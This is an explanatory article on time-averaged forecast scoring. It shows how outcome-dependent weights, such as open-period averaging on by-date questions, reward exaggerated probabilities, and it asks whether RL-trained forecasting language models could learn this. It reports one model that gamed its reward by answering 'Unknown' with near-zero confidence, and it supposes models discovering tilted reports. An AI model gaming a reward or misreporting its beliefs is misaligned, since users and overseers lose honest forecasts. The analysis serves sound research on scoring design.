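# Time-averaged scoring of forecasts and how trained language models could exploit it

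## Forecasting questions, scores and training in brief

In time-averaged scoring, a forecaster states how likely an event is and may revise that probability as often as they like while the question is open. Their final score averages the accuracy of the forecast that stood at each moment. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, uses this method. Since 2025, several companies and universities have also trained language models to forecast, using accuracy scores as the reward. In most of this work the model makes one forecast per question, though some newer training setups add up scores over several dates. Under some averages, both people and models can score better by misreporting their probabilities than by reporting them honestly.

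### The life of a question

Every question begins with a text that defines what would count as Yes. The platform opens the question, and forecasters can enter probabilities until the scheduled close, which is announced in advance. The deciding event is whatever settles the question, such as a vote, an announcement or the passing of a deadline. Finally, the platform resolves the question as Yes or No and can calculate the scores. Forecasters have the full period to forecast unless the deciding event happens before the scheduled close, in which case the question ends early so that nobody earns points for predicting a known outcome.

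Whether a question can end early depends largely on how its author phrased it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained models on questions of both types. One question was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff of February 8, 2026. Either answer was due that same evening, so the date of the answer gave no information about what it was. Another was whether the Trump administration would announce the suspension or termination of the 50% US tariffs on imports from India before March 1, 2026. An announcement could have settled that question as Yes on any day before the deadline, but it could settle as No only when March 1 arrived.

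The tariff question is a by-date question, which has the form "Will X happen before date D?". How long such a question stays open depends on its answer. If it ends early, the answer is Yes, and if it is still open on its last day, the answer is very probably No. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example that runs for longer, whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve Yes in any year before 2030 but can resolve No only in 2030.

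### Scores that reward the believed probability

Two scores dominate the field. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident mistake scores 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher log scores are better, and the maximum is 0. There is no minimum, so the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

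Both are proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. A rule is proper if a forecaster who believes a distribution *F* maximizes their expected score by reporting *F*, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. (Forecasters minimize the Brier score instead, because lower is better.) Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the score is the probability given to the correct outcome, and the question is whether a fair die will land on six. Metaculus calculates that reporting the true probability, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average, while reporting 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

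A little algebra shows why the Brier score doesn't. Let *q* be the probability the forecaster believes and *p* the one they report. With probability *q* the event happens and the score is (1 − *p*)²; otherwise it is *p*². The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which does not depend on *p*. The other term has its minimum, zero, when *p* = *q*. The expected log score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and setting its derivative with respect to *p* to zero also gives *p* = *q*.

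The table below shows this numerically for a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely. The last column uses Metaculus's baseline score, a log score rescaled so that a report of 50% scores 0 and complete confidence in the right answer scores 100.

| Reported probability | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected baseline score (higher is better) |
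|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.170 | +24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 | +28 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.170 | +21 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.196 | −34 |

The report of 99% has the best score if the event happens, which the forecaster thinks is 80% likely, but its average score is worse than the honest report's. This calculation assumes that a Yes and a No count equally, apart from how probable each one is. If the scorer gave the score a larger weight after a Yes than after a No, the honest report would no longer be the best one.

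### Why platforms average over time

Averaging a forecaster's score over the life of a question gives them a reason to be right early, when a forecast is more useful, and to keep their forecast up to date. A platform could instead score only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, as Metaculus does for some purposes with its spot score, but this gives forecasters no reason to be right well before that moment or to update their forecasts after it.

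Metaculus illustrates the method with a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. The forecaster enters nothing on the first day, 40% on the second and 70% on the third, leaves the 70% in place on the fourth, and moves to 80% on the fifth. The baseline scores for the five days are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the average is +27. The unchanged forecast on the fourth day counts as much as a new one. The first day counts as a zero, so someone who expects to beat a coin flip gains by starting at once. If this forecaster had also entered 70% on the first day, with everything else unchanged, the average would have been about ten points higher. In practice Metaculus uses exact timestamps, so a forecast that stands for an hour has a twenty-fourth of the weight of one that stands for a day.

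In the example, the question stays open for all five days, so each day works like a separate question with a proper score and a weight of one fifth. A forecaster who wants the best average should therefore report what they believe each day. By-date questions complicate this because they close early if the event happens. Suppose one is scheduled to stay open for 365 days and the event happens on day 30. The scorer can divide the total by 365, the number of days scheduled (a scheduled-period average), or by 30, the number of days the question was open (an open-period average). With an open-period average, each day's forecast counts about twelve times as much as it would have if the event had never happened.

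### Training a language model to forecast

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program scores it, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. This has worked well for mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer at once. Forecasts take longer to check. However, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that, because a language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, anything after the last date in its training text is still the future for the model. Developers can therefore train on questions whose answers are already known, provided they keep later information away from the model.

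For the Indian tariff question, Turtel and colleagues set the forecasting date at January 15, 2026. The model received news articles published up to that day, wrote out its reasoning and ended with a probability. A separate program established the outcome from later articles. The reward was a proper score of the final probability, such as −(*p* − *y*)², the Brier score with its sign flipped so that higher is better. Nobody graded the reasoning, but training made whatever reasoning tended to precede well-scored probabilities more common. After training on 7,076 such questions with the Brier reward, the openly available model GPT-OSS-120B improved its Brier score on 965 unseen questions from 0.186 to 0.165.

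The usual algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose four attempts at one question give 20%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and the correct answer turns out to be Yes. The Brier rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.01, with a mean of about −0.29. The 60% and 90% answers are above the mean, so the update makes the reasoning behind them more likely and the reasoning behind the other two less likely. Older methods needed a second model to estimate the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) reports that removing it saves about 40% of the memory. The original GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the mean by the spread of the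 group's rewards, but Turtel and colleagues drop this step to preserve the incentives of the scoring rule.

In the example, the 90% answer gets the largest push, and it would get it even if the event had been only 60% likely. Training on single outcomes generally has this effect. In Levy's die example, a model that correctly answers one in six can never receive the maximum reward, and whenever a six comes up it does worse than a model that was certain of a six. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) measures the effect in a simulation of 250 outcomes. An overconfident forecast beat the correct one 60% of the time but had a worse average log score, because its losses were much larger than its wins. Honest probabilities therefore score better only over many questions, as good and bad luck cancel out. A bias in the reward that points the same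 way across many questions would not cancel out, and a model could learn from it just as it learns from real evidence.

### Forecasting models in 2025 and 2026

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they drew one forecasting date at random between the opening and the scheduled close. Their best system, which combined several answers per question, reached a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 for the model before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices. (That system used ReMax, a relative of GRPO; a modified GRPO reached 0.192.) A collection of resolved questions includes by-date questions with distant deadlines only if the event has already happened,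 so the presence of such a question gives away its answer. To avoid this in the test, the team kept only questions whose scheduled close had passed by the time they built the collection.

Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 52,000 questions that other language models had written from news articles. Most of the questions have short free-form answers, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times its size.

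An earlier version of the reward used only an adapted Brier score. The model learned to answer "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of cases, which incurred almost no penalty. That confidence was accurate, since "Unknown" was almost certain to be wrong, but the answer was useless to anyone who wanted a forecast. Adding a bonus for correct answers reduced the share of these responses to about 4%.

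The forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions, all of them by-date, again with a Brier reward. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, reports a rise in Metaculus's baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models it was compared with. Mantic's model describes several scenarios for when the event might occur, each with its own spread of dates, and a tool combines these into the probability that the event comes before the deadline. The model therefore already works with an explicit estimate of when a question might end.

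By November Mantic had a newer agent that does its own research. According to Thinking Machines, it is roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, for a fifteenth of the cost. Anyone who can pay for the computing can also use the method. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a public recipe, with code, that lowered one open model's Brier score from about 0.200 to 0.171 in 128 training steps.

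AI forecasters are now nearly as good as the best human forecasters. Two AI systems, including Mantic's, beat all 600-odd human entrants in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. In a separate contest that season, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Turtel's team, Chandak's team and Mantic each rewarded their models for one forecast per question, so no time average entered the training. *AlphaBet* (2026) instead trains a model on the sum of its scores over several forecast dates, so the choice between a scheduled and an open period affects the reward. It therefore matters which averages still give an honest probability the best expected score, and whether a model trained under one of the others would discover the false probability that has a higher expected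 score.

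## Why weights that depend on the outcome reward false reports

If a score tends to count for more after a Yes than after a No, forecasters improve their expected score by reporting too high a probability. The same formula gives the size of the exaggeration for every proper scoring rule.

### The best report under unequal weights

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. Let *w*₁ be the weight they expect their score to have if the answer is Yes, and *w*₀ the weight they expect if it is No. Their expected weighted Brier score is

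*q* *w*₁ (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) *w*₀ *p*²

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives *q* *w*₁ (1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*) *w*₀ *p*, which rearranges to

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *q* / (1 − *q*) × *w*₁ / *w*₀

The best report therefore has the odds the forecaster believes, multiplied by the ratio of the two weights. As a probability, this tilted report is

*p*\* = *q* *w*₁ / (*q* *w*₁ + (1 − *q*) *w*₀)

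The same answer holds for any proper score *S*. Write *T* for the denominator, *q* *w*₁ + (1 − *q*) *w*₀. The expected weighted score is then

*T* × [*p*\* *S*(*p*, Yes) + (1 − *p*\*) *S*(*p*, No)]

The expression in brackets is the unweighted expected score of somebody who believes *p*\*. Since *S* is proper, no report gives that person a better expected score than *p*\*. The factor *T* doesn't depend on the report, so *p*\* is also the best report for the forecaster, who believes *q*. If *S* is strictly proper, every other report has a worse expected score, including the honest report, *q*.

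Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 60% likely, and the score on that question counts double if the event happens. The forecaster's odds are 3 to 2. Doubling them gives 3 to 1, so the best report is 75%.

| Reported probability | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Expected score, equal weights | Expected score, Yes counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.240 | 0.336 |
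| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.263 | 0.300 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.330 | 0.336 |

With equal weights, an honest report has the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. If Yes outcomes count double, a report of 75% has the best expected score, and exaggerating to 90% does exactly as well as reporting honestly.

A time average can produce these weights. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) gives an example of an event that has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. If a Yes ends the question at the halfway point, the forecast from the first half makes up the whole average after a Yes but only half of it after a No. The ratio of the weights is again 2, and the best report is again 75%, with an expected score of 0.150 compared with 0.168 for an honest 60%.

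Of 100 such questions, about 60 resolve Yes and 40 resolve No. If each Yes counts twice, the record looks like 120 Yes and 40 No, or 75% Yes. Somebody who learned to match that record would arrive at the false probability of 75% without intending to mislead anyone. The formula has the same form as Bayes's rule, which multiplies the odds by how much more probable the evidence is under Yes than under No. An unequal weight therefore shifts the best report as evidence would, even though nobody has observed any evidence.

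The next table gives the best report for several beliefs and ratios. With an open-period average, the ratio is about 12 for the 365-day question that ends on day 30 if the answer is Yes.

| Believed probability | Ratio ½ | Ratio 2 | Ratio 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 75% |
| 60% | 43% | 75% | 95% |
| 95% | 90% | 97% | 99.6% |

The report with the best expected score matches the forecaster's belief only when that belief is exactly 0% or 100%. With a large enough ratio, the best report for any nonzero probability, however small, is close to 100%. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, the best report for a forecaster who believes 10% is 74%.

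### When the tilt disappears

The honest report is best if *w*₁ equals *w*₀, meaning that the expected weight is the same under both outcomes, given everything the forecaster knows when they report. The weight can still vary. A platform can count important questions ten times as much as trivial ones, or give double weight to forecasts made in the first week. It can also draw the weight at random after the question has resolved, if the draw is independent of the answer. In each case the weight multiplies the Yes and No scores equally, so the ratio of *w*₁ to *w*₀ is 1.

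The words "given everything the forecaster knows" matter because weights that are equal on average can still reward false reports. Suppose a platform has two equally common kinds of question, and every question has a 50% chance of resolving Yes. Yes counts double on the first kind, and No counts double on the second. Across the whole platform, Yes and No have the same average weight, 1.5, so a forecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart scores best by reporting 50% throughout. One who can tell them apart scores best by reporting 67% on the first kind and 33% on the second. A check that only compares average weights across the platform would not detect this problem. The better a forecaster understands what drives the weights, the more opportunities they have to gain by misreporting.

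A training algorithm that rescales rewards, as the original GRPO does, can introduce a weight that depends on the outcome even when scores are not averaged over time.

### Averages over time

With weights fixed in advance, an average of proper scores over time is still proper. Let *X* be the outcome, *p*(*t*) the report standing at time *t*, and *w*(*t*) the weight the scorer has assigned to that moment. Using a score for which higher is better, the total is

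∫ *w*(*t*) *S*(*p*(*t*), *X*) d*t*

The expected total equals the integral of the expected scores at each moment. (Swapping the expectation and the integral is allowed because neither the negative Brier score nor the log score ever rises above zero.) Now take a single moment and condition on what the forecaster knows then. Since *w*(*t*) is a known number, it can come outside the expectation:

E[*w*(*t*) *S*(*p*(*t*), *X*) | what is known at *t*] = *w*(*t*) × E[*S*(*p*(*t*), *X*) | what is known at *t*]

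The remaining expression on the right is an ordinary expected score. Because *S* is proper, this score is highest when *p*(*t*) is the probability the forecaster believes at that moment. Honest reporting therefore maximizes the expected score at every moment, and so also maximizes the expected total. Sempere and Lawsen sketch the same argument by treating each day as a separate question with its own Brier score, then making the days arbitrarily short.

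The proof still holds if a question ends early. A scheduled-period average gives each moment the weight 1/*D*, where *D* is the scheduled length, and the moments after the ending add zeros. Forecasters don't know how long the question will last, but they always know whether it is still open, so they know the weight on their current forecast.

In an open-period average the weight is 1/*L*, where *L* is the time the question turns out to have been open. Nobody knows *L* while the question is running, so 1/*L* cannot come outside the expectation. On a by-date question it is also related to the answer, since a No always has *L* = *D* and a Yes has a smaller *L*. For a forecast made at time *t* on a question that is still open, the ratio of the weights is

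*w*₁ / *w*₀ = *D* × E[1/*L* | the answer is Yes, and the question is still open at *t*]

The ratio is always above 1, so the best report is always too high. As the deadline approaches, any Yes that is still possible has *L* close to *D*, so the ratio falls towards 1.

An event with a 25% chance of happening each day, which Sempere and Lawsen use for a related calculation, shows the pattern. Suppose the question lasts at most four days, and each day's forecast counts in full before the event can end the question. The honest probability falls from day to day because fewer chances remain. Applying the formula to each day gives these reports:

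| Day, if the question is still open | Honest probability | Best report, open-period average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 84% |
| 2 | 58% | 68% |
| 3 | 44% | 48% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |

With the open-period average, the tilted forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.178 and the honest ones 0.193. Always dividing by four days instead gives 0.163 for the tilted forecasts and 0.154 for the honest ones, so the honest forecasts score better. The distortion is largest on the first day, when an early warning would be most useful, and is gone by the last day.

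### Judging forecasts only after disasters

The same problem arises in forecasts of quantities such as inflation or rainfall, where the outcome can be any number *y*. A user who cares mainly about extreme values may want to give those outcomes more weight. *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) showed that multiplying a proper score by a weight *w*(*y*) that varies with the outcome makes it improper. If a forecaster believes the probability density is *g*(*y*), their best report is the density proportional to *w*(*y*) × *g*(*y*). With only two possible outcomes, this reduces to the odds formula above.

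The most extreme weighting counts only forecasts that were followed by a disaster and gives all other outcomes a weight of zero. On a yes-or-no question, the best report is then 100%, however unlikely the disaster was. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy as an example of how the public judges forecasts. The earthquake killed 309 people, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning, though Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Forecasters don't face comparable trials when they are right not to give a warning.

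Lerch and colleagues also simulated the problem with 10,000 random outcomes. Their "perfect" forecaster knew part of what determined each outcome and reported the correct distribution. An "extremist" had the same information but shifted every forecast upwards by 2.5, or two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes. On a log score with its sign flipped, so that lower is better, the perfect forecaster averaged 1.22 and the extremist 5.90. But on the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist scored better, averaging 1.88 against the perfect forecaster's 2.30.

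This reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the perfect forecaster's information nearly determined the answer, they still scored better, even on the extreme cases. This is only limited reassurance, because real forecasting questions are usually interesting precisely when the answer is uncertain.

### Can the weights be kept?

The censored likelihood score is one proper way to emphasize part of the range. It gives the forecaster the usual log score if the outcome falls within the region of interest, and otherwise a log score for the total probability they had put outside it. Inflating the probability of a disaster therefore worsens the forecaster's score whenever no disaster occurs. In the simulation, this score ranked the perfect forecaster first again, at 0.164 against 2.205 for the extremist.

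Another method treats a numerical forecast as many yes-or-no questions, such as whether inflation will be below 2%, below 3% and so on. It calculates a Brier score for each threshold and adds the scores up with weights chosen in advance. The weights can vary by threshold but don't depend on the outcome. This is the scheduled-period average with thresholds in place of days.

It is less clear whether weighted scores are worth the added complexity. Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests using the plain log score were often better at identifying the correct forecast, even when the interest was in extremes. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in reply that weighted scores do help when a forecast is good inside the region of interest and poor outside it. For a single yes-or-no question where the region of interest is Yes, the only outcome outside it is No, so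 the censored likelihood score is the ordinary log score, and repairing the weighted score means removing the weight.

Philosophers have argued over a more general version of the question. Epistemic utility theory rates a person's degrees of belief by their accuracy, and its supporters generally require the measure of accuracy to be proper. Levinstein (2018) objects in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory* that how much accuracy matters can depend on the facts. His example is Bill, who wants to know everything about whichever singers are really the most talented. Being right about where Beyoncé was born matters a great deal to Bill if she is one of them, but hardly at all if she isn't. Levinstein proves that no measure can reflect this kind of importance if it is also proper and differentiable, adds up scores for separate beliefs, and always gives better scores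 to beliefs closer to the truth.

His proof applies almost directly to time averages. He takes two possible worlds in which the same statement is true but has different importance, and moves a little probability from one to the other. The statement is as likely as before, so a proper measure should recommend the same degree of belief, but the recommended belief changes because the expected weight has changed. On a by-date question, the two worlds could be a Yes on day 30 and a Yes on day 300. News that the event would come sooner, if it came at all, should not change an honest probability, but an open-period average gives the forecaster a reason to report a higher one.

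Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, accepts the theorem but gets around it by attaching the weights to an improper rule, where Levinstein attaches them to a proper one. Janda's rule is designed so that its own distortion cancels the one the weights introduce.

Janda illustrates this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to erase her memory of the first awakening. Each time, she reports a probability of heads. If the researchers add up her Brier scores, her score counts twice when the coin lands tails, so her best report is ⅓ although the coin is fair. Janda's rule converts a report of ½ into ⅓ before scoring it, so Beauty does best by honestly reporting ½.

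Both results are correct, but Levinstein's is the relevant one for a forecasting platform. To construct the conversion, Janda's scorer needs to know the true probability, which Janda concedes is "a demanding assumption". A platform that knew the true probability would not need forecasters. A much simpler option is to undo the weight after the question has ended, when the platform knows how long it was open. Sempere and Lawsen recommend that if a question ends 30% of the way through its scheduled life, the platform should multiply the average score by 30%, which gives the scheduled-period average.

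### Asking about timing as well

A tilted report mixes a belief about whether the event will happen with a belief about when, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A report of 75% could come from a belief of 60% and a ratio of 2, or from a belief of 20% and a ratio of 12. Scheduled-period averaging elicits honest probabilities, but not the forecaster's expectations about timing or about what they are likely to learn later.

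Those expectations can be valuable. *Dynamically Eliciting Unobservable Information* (Chambers and Lambert, 2014) gives the example of Alice, who is planning a ski trip for Saturday. A hotel room costs $200 if she books on Sunday and $250 later in the week, and a day of snow is worth $500 to her. Bob, a weather expert, puts the chance of snow at 50%. If that is all she knows, she should book on Sunday, for an expected gain of $50. But if Bob also expects his estimate to move to either 20% or 80% by Wednesday, she should wait and book only if it rises. Her expected gain is then $75, which is $25 more than if she had heard only the 50% and booked on Sunday.

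Chambers and Lambert prove that a payment scheme can get Bob to report all of this honestly (they published a later version as *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* in 2021). At the start, Bob reports how likely he thinks each possible later estimate is. On Wednesday he reports the estimate itself. The scheme works as if Alice had drawn up a random set of bets, then used Bob's first report to pick a menu of bets for him and his second to pick one bet from that menu. A false report leads her to choose badly for him. Averaging over all the random sets gives a fixed formula, the two-stage quadratic scoring rule, under which any false report lowers Bob's expected payment. With more dates, the scheme uses menus of menus.

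They also prove that two ordinary scoring rules, one for each report, cannot achieve this. The first rule would have to compare Bob's prediction of his later estimate with the estimate he announces on Wednesday, so he could improve the prediction's score by lying on Wednesday. Time-averaged scores avoid this problem because they don't require a prediction of later estimates. They compare every report with the outcome of the question, which the forecaster normally can't alter.

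### When a report affects later scores

The proof for time averages treats each moment separately, so it assumes that today's report doesn't affect tomorrow's opportunities. *Scoring Rules for Adaptive Multi-stage Questions*, a 2017 course project by Ling and Manek at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example where it does. The forecaster first reports a probability that the NASDAQ stock exchange will do better than the NYSE over the next week. That probability determines the chance of being asked each of two follow-up questions, one about Amazon and Google shares and one about Twitter and Alibaba shares. A report of 60% gives a 60% chance of the Amazon question. Each answer earns a proper quadratic score, and the forecaster's reward is the sum of the scores.

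Suppose the forecaster is confident about Amazon and expects to score 0 on that question, but expects −0.5 on the other. Raising the first report makes the Amazon question more likely to come next. Ling and Manek's formula puts the best first report 12.5 percentage points above the honest one, so a forecaster who believes 60% gets the best expected score by reporting 72.5%. The weights are equal here and each score is proper on its own, but the report is distorted because it influences which question the forecaster is scored on next.

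Giving the first question more weight reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If its score counts ten times as much, the error is at most 5 points. Ling and Manek construct a rule that removes the error by multiplying the score for the first answer by one plus the score on the follow-up, which they require to be non-negative. Their proof treats the outcomes of the two questions as independent, so the size of the multiplier is unrelated to whether the first question resolved Yes or No. If the outcomes were related, the multiplier could become a weight that depends on the outcome.

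## Averaging over the days a question stayed open at Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site run by Good Judgment Inc., which recruits some of its professional "superforecasters" from the top 2% of the site's users. The site uses software from Cultivate Labs, which also built the platform that Georgetown University opened as Foretell and that the American research institute RAND later took over. Sempere and Lawsen showed that this software calculates an open-period average. On by-date questions, it therefore rewards forecasters for reporting probabilities that are too high, sometimes far too high.

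### How the score works

The software calculates a Brier score for every day on which a forecaster has a forecast standing. It averages these daily scores, then multiplies the average by the forecaster's coverage, which is the share of the time the question was open during which they had a forecast standing. Sempere and Lawsen call coverage the "participation rate" and the final score the "participation-rate weighted Brier score".

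Suppose the question opens at time *t*₀, the forecaster enters at *t*₁ and the question ends at *t*₂. The average divides by *t*₂ − *t*₁, and the coverage is (*t*₂ − *t*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₀), so the product is

score = 1 / (*t*₂ − *t*₀) × ∫ (*p*(*t*) − *y*)² d*t*, taken from *t*₁ to *t*₂

The time the forecaster was active cancels out, leaving the time the question was actually open as the denominator. If a question scheduled for 100 days ends after 10, a forecaster who had a forecast standing on all 10 days has a coverage of 100%, rather than the 10% it would be if measured against the schedule.

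This score alone would reward people for not forecasting, because a day without a forecast adds zero, which is a perfect Brier score. The leaderboards therefore use a relative version. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the full formula. For each day, the software subtracts the median forecaster's Brier score from the forecaster's own. It then adds up these differences and divides by the number of days the question was open. A day without a forecast counts the same as a median forecast, and a negative score means the forecaster did better than the median on average.

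Their example has four people and a question that stays open for two days and resolves Yes. Two people forecast 75% and two forecast 25%, and in each pair one starts on the first day and the other on the second. Cultivate Labs adds up the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles the Brier score, so a 75% forecast scores 0.125 and a 25% forecast scores 1.125. The median score is 0.625 on both days. The early 75% forecaster ends with −0.5 and the late one with −0.25, while the early and late 25% forecasters end with +0.5 and +0.25.

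Subtracting the median does not remove the incentive to misreport. A forecaster has little or no influence on the median score, so the report that minimizes their own expected score also minimizes the expected difference. Sempere and Lawsen make the same point about a version that subtracts the score of the crowd's combined forecast.

### A 10% chance reported as 74%

Sempere and Lawsen's main example is a one-year question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks. If the event hasn't happened by then, it can no longer happen, and the question resolves No after 52 weeks. The forecaster reports *p* for the first two weeks and 0% from then on.

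After a Yes, the first two weeks are the question's entire life, so the score is (1 − *p*)². After a No, they are 2 weeks out of 52. The report of 0% is perfect for the other 50 weeks, so the score is 2/52 × *p*². The expected score is

0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × 2/52 × *p*²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.0346 × *p*, so the best report is 0.1 / 0.1346, or 74%.

The odds formula gives the same answer. The forecaster believes the odds of a Yes are 1 to 9. The early forecast has a weight of 1 after a Yes and 1/26 after a No, so the ratio of the weights is 26. Multiplying the odds by 26 gives 26 to 9, a probability of 26/35, or 74%.

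| Report in the first two weeks | Score if Yes | Score if No | Expected score, open-period average | Expected score, scheduled-period average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.0004 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| 74% | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

With the open-period average, a forecaster who honestly reports their 10% belief has by far the worst expected score in the table, worse even than one who claims to be certain the event will happen. Dividing by the scheduled 52 weeks instead gives the honest report the best expected score.

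If everyone else reports an honest 10%, a forecaster who reports 74% gains about 0.056 per question on average, or 0.11 on Cultivate Labs' doubled scale. This is a large advantage, since good forecasters tend to have relative scores of about −0.05 or lower, according to Sempere and Lawsen.

The advantage of reporting 74% comes entirely from the few questions that resolve Yes. In nine questions out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the honest report scores better by 0.02. In the tenth, the report of 74% scores better by 0.74. A forecaster who answers ten such questions has a 35% chance of seeing no Yes at all, in which case honest reporting would look like the better strategy.

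### How large the distortion can become

Sempere and Lawsen follow this with a more extreme example, which contains an arithmetic slip. In the example, an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance afterwards. They give the best report as 99.86%, and add that forecasters might round this up to 100% because the platform accepts only whole percentages. Their calculation uses 1 where it should use the probability, 0.01. The odds formula multiplies odds of 1 to 99 by a ratio of 730, which gives 730 to 99, or 88%. The event would need a first-day probability of at least 21% for the best report to round to 100%.

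They are still correct in general that the best report approaches 100% as the first interval shrinks relative to the length of the question. But the software counts only one forecast per day, so the ratio of the question's length to the first interval cannot exceed the number of days in the schedule. Sempere and Lawsen report that questions rarely run for more than two years. On a question with a 100-day schedule, the best report for the same 1% event is about 50%.

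Both examples put all the risk at one early moment, which makes the distortion unusually large. On many real questions, the event could happen at any time. Suppose a question is scheduled to stay open for 365 days, and a forecaster believes the event has a 20% chance of happening, with every day equally likely. On the first day, the ratio of the weights is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/365, or about 6.5. The table shows how the best report changes over time if the event doesn't happen.

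| Day, if the question is still open | Honest probability | Ratio of the weights | Best report, open-period average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6.5 | 62% |
| 31 | 19% | 2.7 | 38% |
| 91 | 16% | 1.9 | 26% |
| 183 | 11% | 1.4 | 15% |
| 336 | 2% | 1.04 | 2% |

The best report is three times the honest probability on the first day and falls steeply over the first few months. About two fifths of that first-day ratio comes from the possibility that the event happens in the first week, which contains only 2% of the possible dates. Someone who exploits the rule is therefore mostly betting on a very early Yes, in which case a few days of forecasts would make up the whole score.

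Rewording the question doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate the chance that the minister leaves. "Will the minister still be in office on December 31?" can close early only if the answer is No, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting a lower probability than they believe.

Sempere and Lawsen answer the objection that most questions don't have this structure by saying that the affected questions can be the ones where accurate probabilities matter most. They imagine that Good Judgment had asked, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, whether there would be a nuclear exchange within two years. A forecaster who put the risk at 10% over the first two weeks and at zero after that would have got the best expected score by reporting 85% during those two weeks.

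Schuler and colleagues noticed a different problem with the score. In their four-person example, the person who reported 25% on both days ranks below the person who reported it only on the second. They argue that this order is backwards, because the extra mistake came earlier, when less information was available. Their proposed Quality Score weights each day in proportion to the square root of its number, so that late mistakes count more. It also assigns the worst possible score to days without a forecast. However, the Quality Score still divides by a total that depends on when the question ended. In the two-week example, their weights would raise the ratio from 26 to about 127 and the best report from 74% to 93%.

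### Do forecasters exploit it?

There is little evidence from real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen's main example is one Good Judgment Open question, which asked whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before April 23, 2021. They plot the crowd's probability over time and judge that it was much too high at first, as the scoring rule would encourage.

Sempere and Lawsen compare the crowd's curve with two simple benchmarks. The first is Laplace's rule, which estimates the risk of an event from how long it has gone without happening. Prayut had been in power for 2,346 days, so the rule gives about a 7% chance that he would leave in the next 182. The second benchmark starts at 66% and declines as the chance of his leaving would if the daily risk were constant. They say the crowd's curve had a very different shape from either.

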